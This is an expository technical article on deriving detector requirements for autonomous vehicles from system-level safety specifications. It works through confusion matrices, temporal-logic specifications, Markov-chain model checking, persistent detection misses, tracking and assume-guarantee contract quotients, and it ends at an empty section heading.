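# Deriving Perception Requirements from System-Level Safety Specifications in Autonomous Vehicles

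## The driving stack, its detector and its safety requirements

In an autonomous vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates. Safety requirements apply to the vehicle as a whole. For example, it must stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk in at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches. Engineers building the pedestrian detector cannot use this requirement directly, because they need to know what share of pedestrians the detector must find, at what distance, and how many false detections it may report. Deriving perception requirements means working out these detector requirements from the requirements for the whole vehicle.

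### From sensors to brakes

Engineers call the driving software a stack. For most of the field's history, they built it as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists them in order as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control.

A car is driving at 50 km/h towards a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting. Its cameras record images, its lidar (a laser scanner) measures distances, and its radar measures speeds. A localisation module compares these measurements with a map to locate the car and the crosswalk. The detector takes one sensor snapshot, called a frame, and outputs the class and position of each object it finds. A tracker links detections from successive frames, so that the pedestrian is treated as a single object with a speed and a heading. It can also keep track of an object for a frame or two when the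 detector misses it. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be in a few seconds, the planner chooses a path that ends before the crosswalk, and the control software converts that path into brake pressure. The planner and control software together make up the controller.

By the next frame, the car has moved and the scene has changed slightly. The detector, controller, vehicle and surroundings continuously affect one another, which engineers call a closed loop. At ten frames a second, this car travels 1.4 metres between frames. With firm braking, at 6 m/s², it needs about 16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian comes within the detector's range at 40 metres, the detector has about 17 frames to report them before the car can no longer stop in time.

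### Counting a detector's mistakes

The counts below are for results within ten metres of the car. They come from Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on their joint papers. The three researchers ran PointPillars, an open-source lidar detector, on nuScenes, a public collection of annotated drives, and sorted the results by distance.

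| Detector's report | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,849 | 11 | 369 |
| Other object | 56 | 5,697 | 47 |
| Nothing | 1,002 | 621 | 6,117 |

This kind of table, called a confusion matrix, shows how often the detector reports each possible class for each true class. The first column covers 2,907 pedestrians. The detector reported 1,849 of them as pedestrians, so its detection rate for pedestrians, also called the true positive rate or recall, is 64%. It reported nothing for 1,002 of them, and these are called misses.

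Precision is calculated along the row instead. Of 2,229 pedestrian reports, 1,849 were correct, so precision is 83%. (The chapter uses a variant that weights false alarms by how common each class is.) The other 380 reports were false alarms, and expressing them as a rate requires choosing a denominator. Empty road has no natural unit to count, so the 6,117 in the corner depends on the counting method. False alarms per frame or per hour are often more useful. Over the 6,019 frames in the data, 380 false alarms come to about one in every sixteen frames.

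A detection rate of 64% is less alarming than it sounds, partly because PointPillars dates from 2019 and a production detector should do much better. The counts are also per frame. nuScenes has two annotated frames a second, so a person who stands at the kerb for ten seconds appears in this table twenty times, and a detector that misses them in seven of those frames still detects them in the other thirteen. How much the seven misses matter depends on when they occur and what the car does in the meantime.

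### Existence, class and state

Perception can be wrong about whether an object exists, its class, or its state (position, speed and size). In the table, the 1,002 misses and 369 phantom pedestrians are existence errors, and the 56 pedestrians the detector misclassified as other objects are class errors.

The danger of a class error depends on the controller. Badithela and colleagues' controller stops for a pedestrian and drives on for anything else, so for their car those 56 reports are as dangerous as missed detections. A controller that stopped for any object near the crosswalk would brake correctly all 56 times. Class errors can also cause needless braking, for example when the software mistakes a car on a billboard for a real one (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026, *Connected Dependability Cage*).

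The table omits state errors because the chapter assumes that the detector places every object perfectly, but these errors still matter. If the software places the pedestrian four metres too far away and the error persists, the car brakes four metres too late and stops on the crosswalk. If the tracker reports a walking pedestrian as standing still, the planner may predict that a lane will be empty when the pedestrian will be in it.

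The boundaries between these errors depend partly on convention. Counting detections requires a rule for when a report matches a real object, and Badithela and colleagues match them by comparing position and orientation. Under a strict rule, a pedestrian detected at an inaccurate position can count as both a miss and a phantom.

### Writing down what the car must do

In the chapter's running example, the car must stop at the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. The example makes this precise by dividing the road into one-metre cells and requiring the car to halt in the last cell before the crosswalk. The requirement is written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The two that matter most here are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). □a holds if a is true at every step of a run, and ◇a holds if a is true at some step,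 now or later.

Let p stand for "a pedestrian is at the crosswalk", c for "the car is in the last cell before it", e for "the car is in an earlier cell" and h for "the car's speed is zero". With → for "implies", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the specification has three parts:

□(p → (c → h))

□(¬p → ¬(c ∧ h))

□¬(e ∧ h)

The first line requires the car to be stationary whenever it is in the last cell and a pedestrian is present. The second forbids the car from being stationary in that cell when there is no pedestrian, and the third forbids it from stopping before it reaches that cell. All three use only the "always" operator. A requirement that the car reach the crosswalk at some point would need the "eventually" operator, written ◇c.

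The letter p refers to the real pedestrian, but the controller receives only the detector's report. A car with perfect perception and a correct controller would satisfy the formula on every run. If the detector errs at random, some runs satisfy the formula and others do not, so the useful measure is the probability that a run of the closed loop satisfies it. This is called the satisfaction probability. A complete system-level specification therefore consists of a formula and a required satisfaction probability, such as 0.999.

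Without the second line, a car could pass by stopping at every crosswalk, whether or not anyone was there, and false alarms would carry no penalty.

### The forward and the backward question

Badithela and colleagues pose the forward question of how probable it is that the car satisfies a given formula, given the detector's error rates, the controller, the car's starting position and speed, and what is really at the crosswalk. Within their model, this question has exactly one answer.

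The backward question is which detectors would reach the target probability. Usually many would, because the target imposes only one inequality on the confusion matrix. A three-class matrix has nine entries, six of which can vary freely once each column is normalized to sum to one. A detector with more misses and fewer false alarms may therefore do as well as one with fewer misses and more false alarms.

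The controller also affects which detection rates are acceptable. Suppose, as a toy case, that a controller stops the car as soon as the detector reports a pedestrian, and that the car must brake in time with probability 0.999. If the detector gets n independent looks and has detection rate d, it misses the pedestrian every time with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. With one look, d must be 99.9%. With three looks, 90% is enough, and with six, about 68%.

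At 30 km/h the same car needs under 6 metres to stop, which gives the detector about 41 frames instead of 17. This formula isn't suitable for setting a real requirement, though, because successive frames are similar. A pedestrian hidden in one is probably hidden in the next, so 17 frames may provide only a few independent chances of detection.

The extra looks also create more chances for false alarms. If each look has a 2% chance of detecting a pedestrian who isn't there, this controller stops unnecessarily on 6% of approaches with three looks and 11% with six. In this example, a more cautious controller can tolerate a lower detection rate but needs a lower false-alarm rate per look. Developers of driving software tend to prioritise recall for safety, but Badithela and colleagues show that maximising it is not always the best way to meet the full specification. A minimum detection rate therefore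 means little unless the controller is also specified. Engineers can record that dependence in a contract, which states what a component assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

### What practitioners report

Practitioners say it is hard to derive perception requirements from system-level safety goals. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al.) reports on seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022, with 19 people from five companies. Seventeen of them talked about breaking requirements down. One described the textbook method, which is to start with a goal such as hitting an object no "more than once in a billion hours", sketch an architecture, and divide the goal among its parts. For comparison, the nuScenes frames behind the table above cover about fifty minutes of driving. Another interviewee thought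 the method was hopeless for an autonomous vehicle because no set of requirements could capture its behaviour. An engineer who worked with system-level requirements could estimate roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the labels in the training data had to be.

One interviewee asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. The answer also depends on how the car responds to a detection. If half of all pedestrian detections are false, a car that brakes hard for every detection is a hazard to the traffic behind, while one that slows gently may be tolerable.

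Some teams use redundancy so that each algorithm can have a less strict requirement. They run several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, which makes it unlikely that all of them will miss the same pedestrian. This works only to the extent that the misses are independent, and they are not when a parked van hides a person from both camera and lidar.

The researchers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. The study is good evidence that practitioners struggle to break requirements down, but it cannot show how far the companies' targets are from the right ones, because confidentiality kept the actual targets out of the interviews. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer analysis of the same interviews, adds that practitioners often negotiate safety goals with component suppliers,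 and that they check quality by tracking key metrics over catalogues of driving scenarios.

A requirement can also become outdated after it is derived. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people from car companies and research institutes between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean the backlog that builds up when data, models and sensors change and the written requirements are not updated to match. For instance, if a new lidar has a different range, a minimum detection rate based on the old lidar may no longer be right.

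One machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement on a new model was that any regression be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. This rule is sensible for shipping software, but it would let the pedestrian detection rate at some distance fall below a derived minimum if something else improved. Saeeda and Abraham argue that the debt leads to more missed detections and false alarms, which is plausible, though interviews cannot measure this effect. They add that requirements from older architectures can contradict newer, end-to-end designs.

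In end-to-end training, developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving plan against one objective, and much of the industry had moved to this approach by 2026. Tesla replaced its hand-written stack with a single network in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, and Rivian and NVIDIA are pursuing similar designs. The term refers to the training method and does not specify an architecture, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo trains end to end but still has its network output objects explicitly, and it uses them to check the software's correctness during driving, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end stack with a safety-certified one that has its own perception and planning. A detector requirement can still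 apply in such cars, but it guarantees less than it used to. The calculation by Badithela and colleagues assumes a controller that acts only on the detector's reports, whereas Waymo's planning component also receives embeddings, learned numerical summaries of the scene that no confusion matrix covers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe action. If a network does not output objects, a minimum detection rate cannot apply to it, and developers must set the requirement on the driving itself or on the detector of a separate safety layer, if the car has one.

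## From a detector's error rates to the probability of safe driving

When a car's controller acts on a detector's object reports, engineers can use the detector's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the car satisfies its safety specification. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) give a method for this in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. For a simple enough car, engineers can also work backwards by hand, from a required probability to the error rates the detector must meet. The result then depends heavily on whether a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame tends to miss the same pedestrian in the next, which a confusion matrix does not record.

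### One approach as a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues divide the road into 65 cells and put the crosswalk at cell 57, so the car has to stop in cell 56. Speed is a whole number of cells per time step, from 0 to 10, and can change by at most one unit per step. The car's state is its position and speed, which gives 65 × 11 = 715 states. Whatever is at the crosswalk stays there for the whole run.

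At each step the detector reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Its probabilities, which are illustrative, depend on what is really there:

| Detector's report | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats every report as correct and keeps no record of earlier ones. If the detector reports that nothing is there, the controller speeds the car up by one unit, up to a maximum. If it reports an object other than a pedestrian, the controller slows the car by one unit at a time until the speed is 1, then holds that speed. If it reports a pedestrian, the controller follows a stopping plan that the program TuLiP derived from the specification.

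To build the model for a real pedestrian, fix the first column of the table. Then take each state in turn, look up what the controller does after each of the three reports, and find the state that results. If two reports lead to the same state, add their probabilities. For example, a car in cell 20 at speed 8 moves to cell 28 whatever the detector reports. It arrives at speed 7 after a report of a pedestrian or another object, because the controller slows for both, and at speed 9 after a report of nothing. Arriving at speed 7 therefore has probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 0.8, and arriving at speed 9 has probability 0.2. In general,

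Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all reports y in O(s, s′).

Here x is the true class, C(y, x) is the table's entry for report y in column x, and O(s, s′) is the set of reports that lead the controller to move the car from state s to state s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker, a program that tests such models against logical formulas, then calculates the probability of satisfying the specification from each state. Badithela and colleagues used Storm; PRISM is another model checker. For this specification, the calculation amounts to working back from the crosswalk, since the probability in any state is the weighted average of the probabilities in the states that can follow it. Both programs have handled chains with billions of states, so they can easily handle this one, which has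 715.

This provably gives the right number. Detector errors are the only source of chance in the model, so every possible run of the car matches one path through the chain, and every path matches a run. The probability of a path's opening stretch is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that satisfy the formula gives the satisfaction probability. The multiplication relies on the assumption that each report is a fresh draw from the column, whatever the detector reported one step earlier.

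### Stopping from different speeds

When a pedestrian is at the crosswalk, the probability that the car satisfies its specification falls as its initial speed rises. A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in one step, so only the detector's output in cell 55 matters. Badithela and colleagues use this to show that the car correctly drives past an object that isn't a pedestrian with probability 13/15. By the same reasoning, it stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%.

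A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 must slow down on all ten steps to stop in cell 56, because even its hardest braking takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. On the first nine steps, the car slows whether the detector reports a pedestrian or another object. On the tenth, only a report of a pedestrian takes the car from speed 1 to 0. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895, though Badithela and colleagues print it as 0.895. The car fails on 91% of approaches, not the roughly 10% that the printed figure implies.

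Working back from the crosswalk gives the same figure. The probability of success is 0.667 in cell 55 at speed 1, 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533 in cell 53 at speed 2, and 0.427 in cell 50 at speed 3. Continuing back to cell 1 gives 0.0895.

The decline has one exception, a slight rise from speed 9 to speed 10. Badithela and colleagues attribute it to the position of the crosswalk, which means that at speed 10 the car must brake from the start, so mistaking the pedestrian for another object helps it slow down. The maximum speed makes little difference to a car that starts slowly, because gaining three units of speed takes three consecutive wrong reports that nothing is there, which have a probability of 0.8%.

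When there is no pedestrian, the pattern reverses. A fast car is less likely to stop by mistake, so it satisfies the specification more often than a slow one. The sweep over precision and recall shows the same conflict, since no single setting is best for all three true classes. Engineers who know how often pedestrians wait at a crosswalk can combine the three results into a weighted average, but on a road with few pedestrians, a car that rarely stops could then score well.

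Using one column for the whole approach means assuming that the detector performs as well from 50 cells away as from one. The authors later used separate matrices for separate distance bands. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varies when errors occur by letting perception fail in only one braking state at a time, and compares the resulting accident probabilities.

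### Solving for the detection rate

Suppose the target probability of safe driving, P, is 0.999. Suppose also that the detector makes no class errors, so it reports a real pedestrian with probability d and otherwise reports nothing. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten correct reports out of ten, so P = d¹⁰, and d must be 99.99% to meet the target.

Next, change only the controller, so that it commits to stopping after a single detection. With n frames in which the car can still stop, the earlier toy formula applies:

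P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, and therefore d = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For P = 0.999 and ten frames, d is 0.5. The required detection rate is therefore 99.99% with one controller and 50% with the other, and the controllers differ only in how they handle old reports.

The formula soon gives implausible answers. The car from the first section, driving at 50 km/h with about 17 frames available, would need a detection rate of only 33%. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a detector is right 99% of the time and processes 20 images a second, and a crash requires a full second of misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all 20 images is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is lower than any real machine could achieve.

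### When misses persist

Successive frames look much alike, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame tends to miss them in the next. A confusion matrix doesn't record how often this happens. PointPillars had a 64% detection rate within ten metres. A detector with that rate might find every pedestrian in a random 64% of frames, or it might find the same 64% of pedestrians in every frame and never find the rest. The confusion matrix would be the same in both cases. But if the car has six frames and its controller needs only one detection to stop, it would stop for 99.8% of pedestrians in the first case and 64% in the second.

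If misses persist completely, n drops out of the formula and P = d. The detection rate must then be 0.999 however many frames there are. Real detectors presumably fall somewhere in between. To see how much a little persistence costs, let m be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian it missed in the frame before. It misses n frames in a row with probability (1 − d) × mⁿ⁻¹, and the detection rates needed for P = 0.999 are:

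| Chance that a miss follows a miss | One frame | Three frames | Six frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than after a detection (independent) | 99.9% | 90% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 99.84% | 99.69% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With an 80% chance of repeating a miss, the average gap lasts five frames, or half a second at ten frames a second. Gaps that long remove nearly all the benefit of having six frames. Extra frames help again once they span more time than a typical gap. With 17 frames and the same 80% chance, the required rate falls to about 96%.

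Persistence can also raise the satisfaction probability, as it does for the car that needs ten correct reports in a row. If the detector repeats its first report in every frame, the car stops whenever that report is correct, and its satisfaction probability rises from 9% to 67%. Assuming independent frames therefore makes a car look safer if its controller acts on any single detection, and less safe if its controller needs an unbroken series of them.

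Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call it unrealistic to assume that misses are independent from frame to frame when a complex detector updates frequently. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, a lidar detector follows a distant dark car, loses it for three frames and then finds it again, though the car was there throughout. Suppose the detector misses 5% of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and a tracker that had put the probability that the car exists at 0.999 should now lower it to 0.11. If misses tend to persist, with a half-life of one frame, the figure is 0.875. One example does not establish how strongly misses persist in general, but it shows how far off a tracker's estimate can be when it assumes independence.

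### What a tracker repairs

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later chapter by the same researchers, finds satisfaction probabilities for PointPillars far below the usual safety targets of 1 − 10⁻⁶ or stricter, and gives the lack of tracking as one reason.

Suppose a tracker keeps a pedestrian on its list permanently after one report. The car that starts at speed 10 then needs only one report of a pedestrian to stop, provided that nothing worse than reports of another object comes before it. By a rough calculation, this raises its chance of stopping from 9% to 77%. But the tracker also keeps every false alarm. A car moving at speed 1 towards an empty crosswalk gets 55 reports on the way, each with a 3/15 chance of falsely indicating a pedestrian, so it would correctly drive on in only about five approaches per million.

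A usable tracker therefore has to drop old objects, and it usually waits for more than one detection before it adds a new one. If the car brakes only after two detections in six independent frames, rather than one, the required detection rate rises from 68% to 82%. But a 2% false-alarm rate per frame then causes a needless stop on 0.6% of approaches instead of 11%.

Choosing how quickly to drop an object is harder. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and another five misses lead to a crash. If the detection rate is 90% and misses are independent, the probability of missing the car in 14 given frames in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. At the same detection rate, the probability is 2.5% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The nine-frame allowance is therefore fairly weak protection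 against persistent misses.

Trackers deal best with what *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) calls a momentarily missed detection, where the detector's score for an object drops in one frame and recovers in the next. To pick out longer errors, *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an error as persistent if it covers the same spot in 10 of 15 frames. Fifteen frames is half a second of video, the estimated critical reaction time. If a detector missed an object independently in 10% of frames, about two in every ten million 15-frame windows would meet that test, so misses that meet it are almost certainly not independent.

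Tracking also can't help with an object the detector hasn't found yet. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) found that most of the video detection methods it tested greatly increased the delay before the first detection while largely preserving average precision, the usual accuracy score. A team that chose its detector by average precision could lose several of its 17 frames without noticing.

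Persistent false alarms can also make a tracker register objects that don't exist. Motro and Ghosh describe a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles that a detector repeatedly reported as a vehicle, with about 15% confidence each time. In their simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such reports as independent evidence assigns a 99.8% probability that the vehicle exists. They changed their tracker to allow for persistent false alarms and persistent misses, and tested it on ten KITTI scenes. Allowing for false alarms raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Allowing for misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points. They suggest this may be because the tracker already handled occlusion separately, which left few unexplained misses.

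Even a perfect detection rate does not make a car safe if the tracker fails. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a jaywalker whom the detector found in every frame, but whom the tracker lost at random and then treated as a new object. As the chance of losing the track approached one half per frame, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian and the car would cross paths, and the car did not brake. The paper compares this failure with the fatal crash of a test vehicle in March 2018.

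### Error models with memory

Those simulations used a perception error model, a statistical model that replaces the sensors and the perception software. It takes the list of objects present in a simulation and returns the list that perception would have produced, including errors. The planner and controller then act on that list, so there is no need to render realistic camera images.

A confusion matrix is a very simple error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy built a more detailed one by running YOLO, an image-based detector, on KITTI and recording which of 37,498 obstacles it found. They then trained a small neural network to predict detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Training minimised cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. The model doesn't use earlier detections, but misses still persist to some extent because a distant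 or half-hidden car usually stays that way for a while.

In a simulated emergency stop from 70 km/h, this model gave an estimated crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error almost as large. The estimate is a poor guide to crash risk on real roads. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections. If low sun blinded the camera long enough to cause a crash in one of every million such stops, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times their estimate.

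A model with memory keeps track of whether the detector found the object in the previous frame. Piazzoni and colleagues built one as a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed. They set the long-run share of time in each state and the average time before a switch, up to ten seconds, and connected the model to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The longest gap without a detection mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. The 75% threshold is specific to that version of Apollo in that scenario and shouldn't be reused in a requirement for another car. The result suggests that a detector requirement should limit the length of gaps as well as the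 miss rate.

Those experiments used invented error rates, but Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted theirs to data. They ran nuScenes sensor recordings through Apollo's perception software, matched its output to the annotated objects, and marked each object in each annotated frame as detected or missed. They then grouped the objects by direction (30-degree sectors), distance (10-metre rings) and visibility (four levels).

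Fitting the chain for each group is mostly counting. The probability of going from state k to state l is the number of times objects did so, divided by the number of times they were in state k and had a next annotated frame. If the detector missed objects in a group 200 times and missed them again in the next annotated frame in 150 of those cases, the chance that a miss follows a miss is 75%. Five more parameters per group describe the errors in distance and direction. Because many groups contain few objects, Piazzoni and colleagues smoothed the estimates, giving groups with no data the average of their neighbours and leaving the values for groups with plenty of data unchanged.

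In the fitting, a report could count as a detection even if it was up to ten metres from an object, so some misses were treated as position errors. nuScenes has annotations only every half second, so the fitted chain describes persistence over that interval and must be converted for a simulation at ten frames a second. If the overall miss rate is 20%, a 75% chance of a repeated miss after half a second corresponds to about 94% from one frame to the next. This assumes that misses also follow a two-state Markov chain between annotations, which can't be confirmed from the data.

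Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate error models for a camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar, and ran each 500 times against a jaywalking pedestrian. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. All three models detected the pedestrian at similar rates, so a requirement on the detection rate alone would not have distinguished them. The camera's large position errors caused the failures. Validation of error models remains weak. An error model is good if the car behaves the same with it as with the real perception system, but checking this for a model fitted to real data takes physical tests. Researchers usually check instead that the errors have the right size and distribution.

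Other error models represent memory in more elaborate ways. The survey in the same paper lists recurrent neural networks, hidden Markov models and a recurrent generative network. Most were fitted to private data, which makes the models hard to compare.

If engineers know how long gaps last, they can also design the controller around them. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a continuous-time two-state chain to model detection in adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. In their milder setting, detection lasts two seconds on average and a gap lasts a quarter of a second, so the car ahead goes undetected 11% of the time. All four controllers they tested handled this. They then shortened the average period of detection to a third of a second and kept the gaps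 the same, so the car ahead went undetected 43% of the time. The three standard controllers failed, in some cases with a collision within seconds, while the one designed using the chain's rates stayed stable.

So short gaps in detection can still be dangerous when they happen often enough. But Yan and colleagues supplied the rates in advance, and they note that real rates may change with weather, traffic and light. Their model also keeps an estimate of the relative speed available while the detector misses the leading car. They justify this on the grounds that the leading car drives at a constant speed, but its speed varied in the harder test.

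The method of Badithela and colleagues can also handle memory. Adding the last report to the chain's state, alongside the car's position and speed, raises the number of states from 715 to 2,145. A tracker that drops an object after nine misses needs a counter, which multiplies the number of states by at most ten. Storm could solve such a chain easily. But the detector's data would have to change, because each transition would need the probability of a report given the previous one, and a confusion matrix counts each frame separately.

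## Contracts and the quotient operation

Engineers can solve for a detection rate by hand when the controller is simple and the detector is the only uncertain part. In a real driving stack, many components work properly only under certain conditions, and the detector's requirement depends on all of them. Given a requirement on the whole vehicle and a description of the existing parts, contract theory yields the least demanding requirement on the missing part. This requirement is called the quotient and is written like a division, with the contract of the whole system over the contract of the known part.

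### What a contract contains

The theory is built on behaviours, each of which assigns a value to every variable at every moment. For example, a complete record of the distances, reports, speeds and brake commands as a car approaches a crosswalk is one behaviour. A component is the set of behaviours that can occur when it is running. A property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion, such as "the car stops before the crosswalk". A component satisfies a property if all of its behaviours are in the property's set. When engineers connect two components, only behaviours possible for both can occur, so the combination is the intersection of the two sets.

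A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. An environment of the contract is any component that satisfies A. An implementation is any component that satisfies G when connected to any of those environments.

The car from the first section needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Suppose its controller and brakes already exist, and the controller allows another 2 metres for errors in the pedestrian's reported position. The contract for the controller and brakes could assume that the speed limit is at most 50 km/h and that the detector places the pedestrian within 2 metres of the true position. It could guarantee that the car stops within 18 metres of the point where it first receives a report.

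An implementation need not meet the guarantees G when the assumptions A fail. Two contracts with the same assumptions therefore have the same implementations if their guarantees differ only where those assumptions fail. To get a single contract for each set of environments and implementations, theorists add every behaviour outside A to the guarantees, which turns G into G ∪ ¬A. (The symbol ∪ means "or", ∩ means "and", and ⊆ means "is contained in".) Contracts in this form are called saturated, and the set formulas below assume this form.

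### Refinement, composition and merging

A contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) refines C₂ = (A₂, G₂), written C₁ ≤ C₂, if

A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂.

A contract refines another if it accepts at least as many environments and guarantees at least as much. Brakes that stop the car within 17 metres and tolerate position errors of 3 metres would meet a refinement of the example contract, so engineers could fit them without checking the rest of the car again.

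Composition gives the contract of two connected components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The pair guarantees everything each part guarantees. Its environment must meet both parts' assumptions, except those that one part already meets for the other. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) makes this exception because it contains the behaviours that cannot occur when both parts meet their guarantees. For example, if two buffers are in series, the first might accept an input i ≤ 2 and give an output o ≤ i, while the second accepts o ≤ 1 and gives o′ ≤ o. The pair needs i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. The environment doesn't have to control o because the first buffer keeps it at or below i.

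Merging combines two contracts for the same component, often written by different teams:

C₁ • C₂ = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂)).

In a merged contract, both guarantees hold when both assumptions hold. Suppose one team specifies a detector's accuracy in daylight and another specifies its processing time for up to 50 objects. The merged contract guarantees both accuracy and processing time in daylight with up to 50 objects. At night it guarantees neither. A separate operation, conjunction, would keep each guarantee whenever its own assumption held.

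### Deriving the quotient

Let C = (A, G) be the contract for the whole system and C′ = (A′, G′) the contract for the known part. The quotient C/C′ is the least demanding contract C″ = (A″, G″), meaning the largest in the refinement order, for which C′ ∥ C″ refines C. The problem of specifying a missing component goes back at least to work on communication protocols in 1983. A standard review of contract theory still listed the quotient for assume-guarantee contracts as unknown when Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues published a general formula in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* in 2018.

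One of their derivations takes only a few lines. The composition refines C exactly when three conditions hold:

A ∩ G′ ⊆ A″

A ∩ G″ ⊆ A′

G′ ∩ G″ ⊆ G

The system's environment and the known part must together satisfy the missing part's assumptions. The environment and the missing part must do the same for the known part. The two parts together must meet the system's guarantee.

The least demanding contract has the smallest A″ and the largest G″ that these conditions permit. The smallest A″ is A ∩ G′. The second condition limits G″ to behaviours that are in A′ or outside A, and the third limits it to those that are in G or outside G′. The largest G″ is therefore (A′ ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G ∪ ¬G′), which for saturated contracts simplifies to give

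C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

This also proves that the quotient is optimal. A contract meets the three conditions, and so completes the system, exactly when it refines C/C′.

The missing part may rely on the system's assumptions A and the known part's guarantees G′, and has no obligations if either fails. It must ensure the system's guarantee G and the known part's assumptions A′. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes this operation compactly as swapping the known part's assumptions and guarantees, then merging the result with the system contract.

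In the crosswalk example, the system must stop before the crosswalk on roads with a limit of 50 km/h, and the detector is the missing component. Because the known part stops the car within 18 metres, the term G requires a first report at least 18 metres before the crosswalk. The term A′ requires a position within 2 metres of the true one.

Engineers who write requirements by hand can easily leave out A′. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, because the camera image and lidar scan must line up. A controller that turns fast can meet every requirement about reaching the destination and still cause a failure by degrading perception. Unit tests may not reveal this, because they often replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in that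 works at any turning speed. Damera and colleagues compute the quotient to specify the task given to a language model that programs the robot's controller, because the model has no information about the neighbouring components beyond its instructions.

Excusing the missing part when the known part violates G′ needs care if the missing part is there for redundancy. Suppose the system must report every pedestrian, the known part is a camera detector that guarantees this, and the missing part is a lidar detector meant as a backup. The quotient requires nothing of the lidar detector, because the system's guarantee already holds while the camera works and the lidar detector is excused when the camera fails. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also define a lower quotient, under which the missing part must meet its guarantee even when the known part violates its own. Both quotients give the same system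 contract when composed with the known part, so engineers cannot use the algebra to choose between them.

### Quotients worked out by hand

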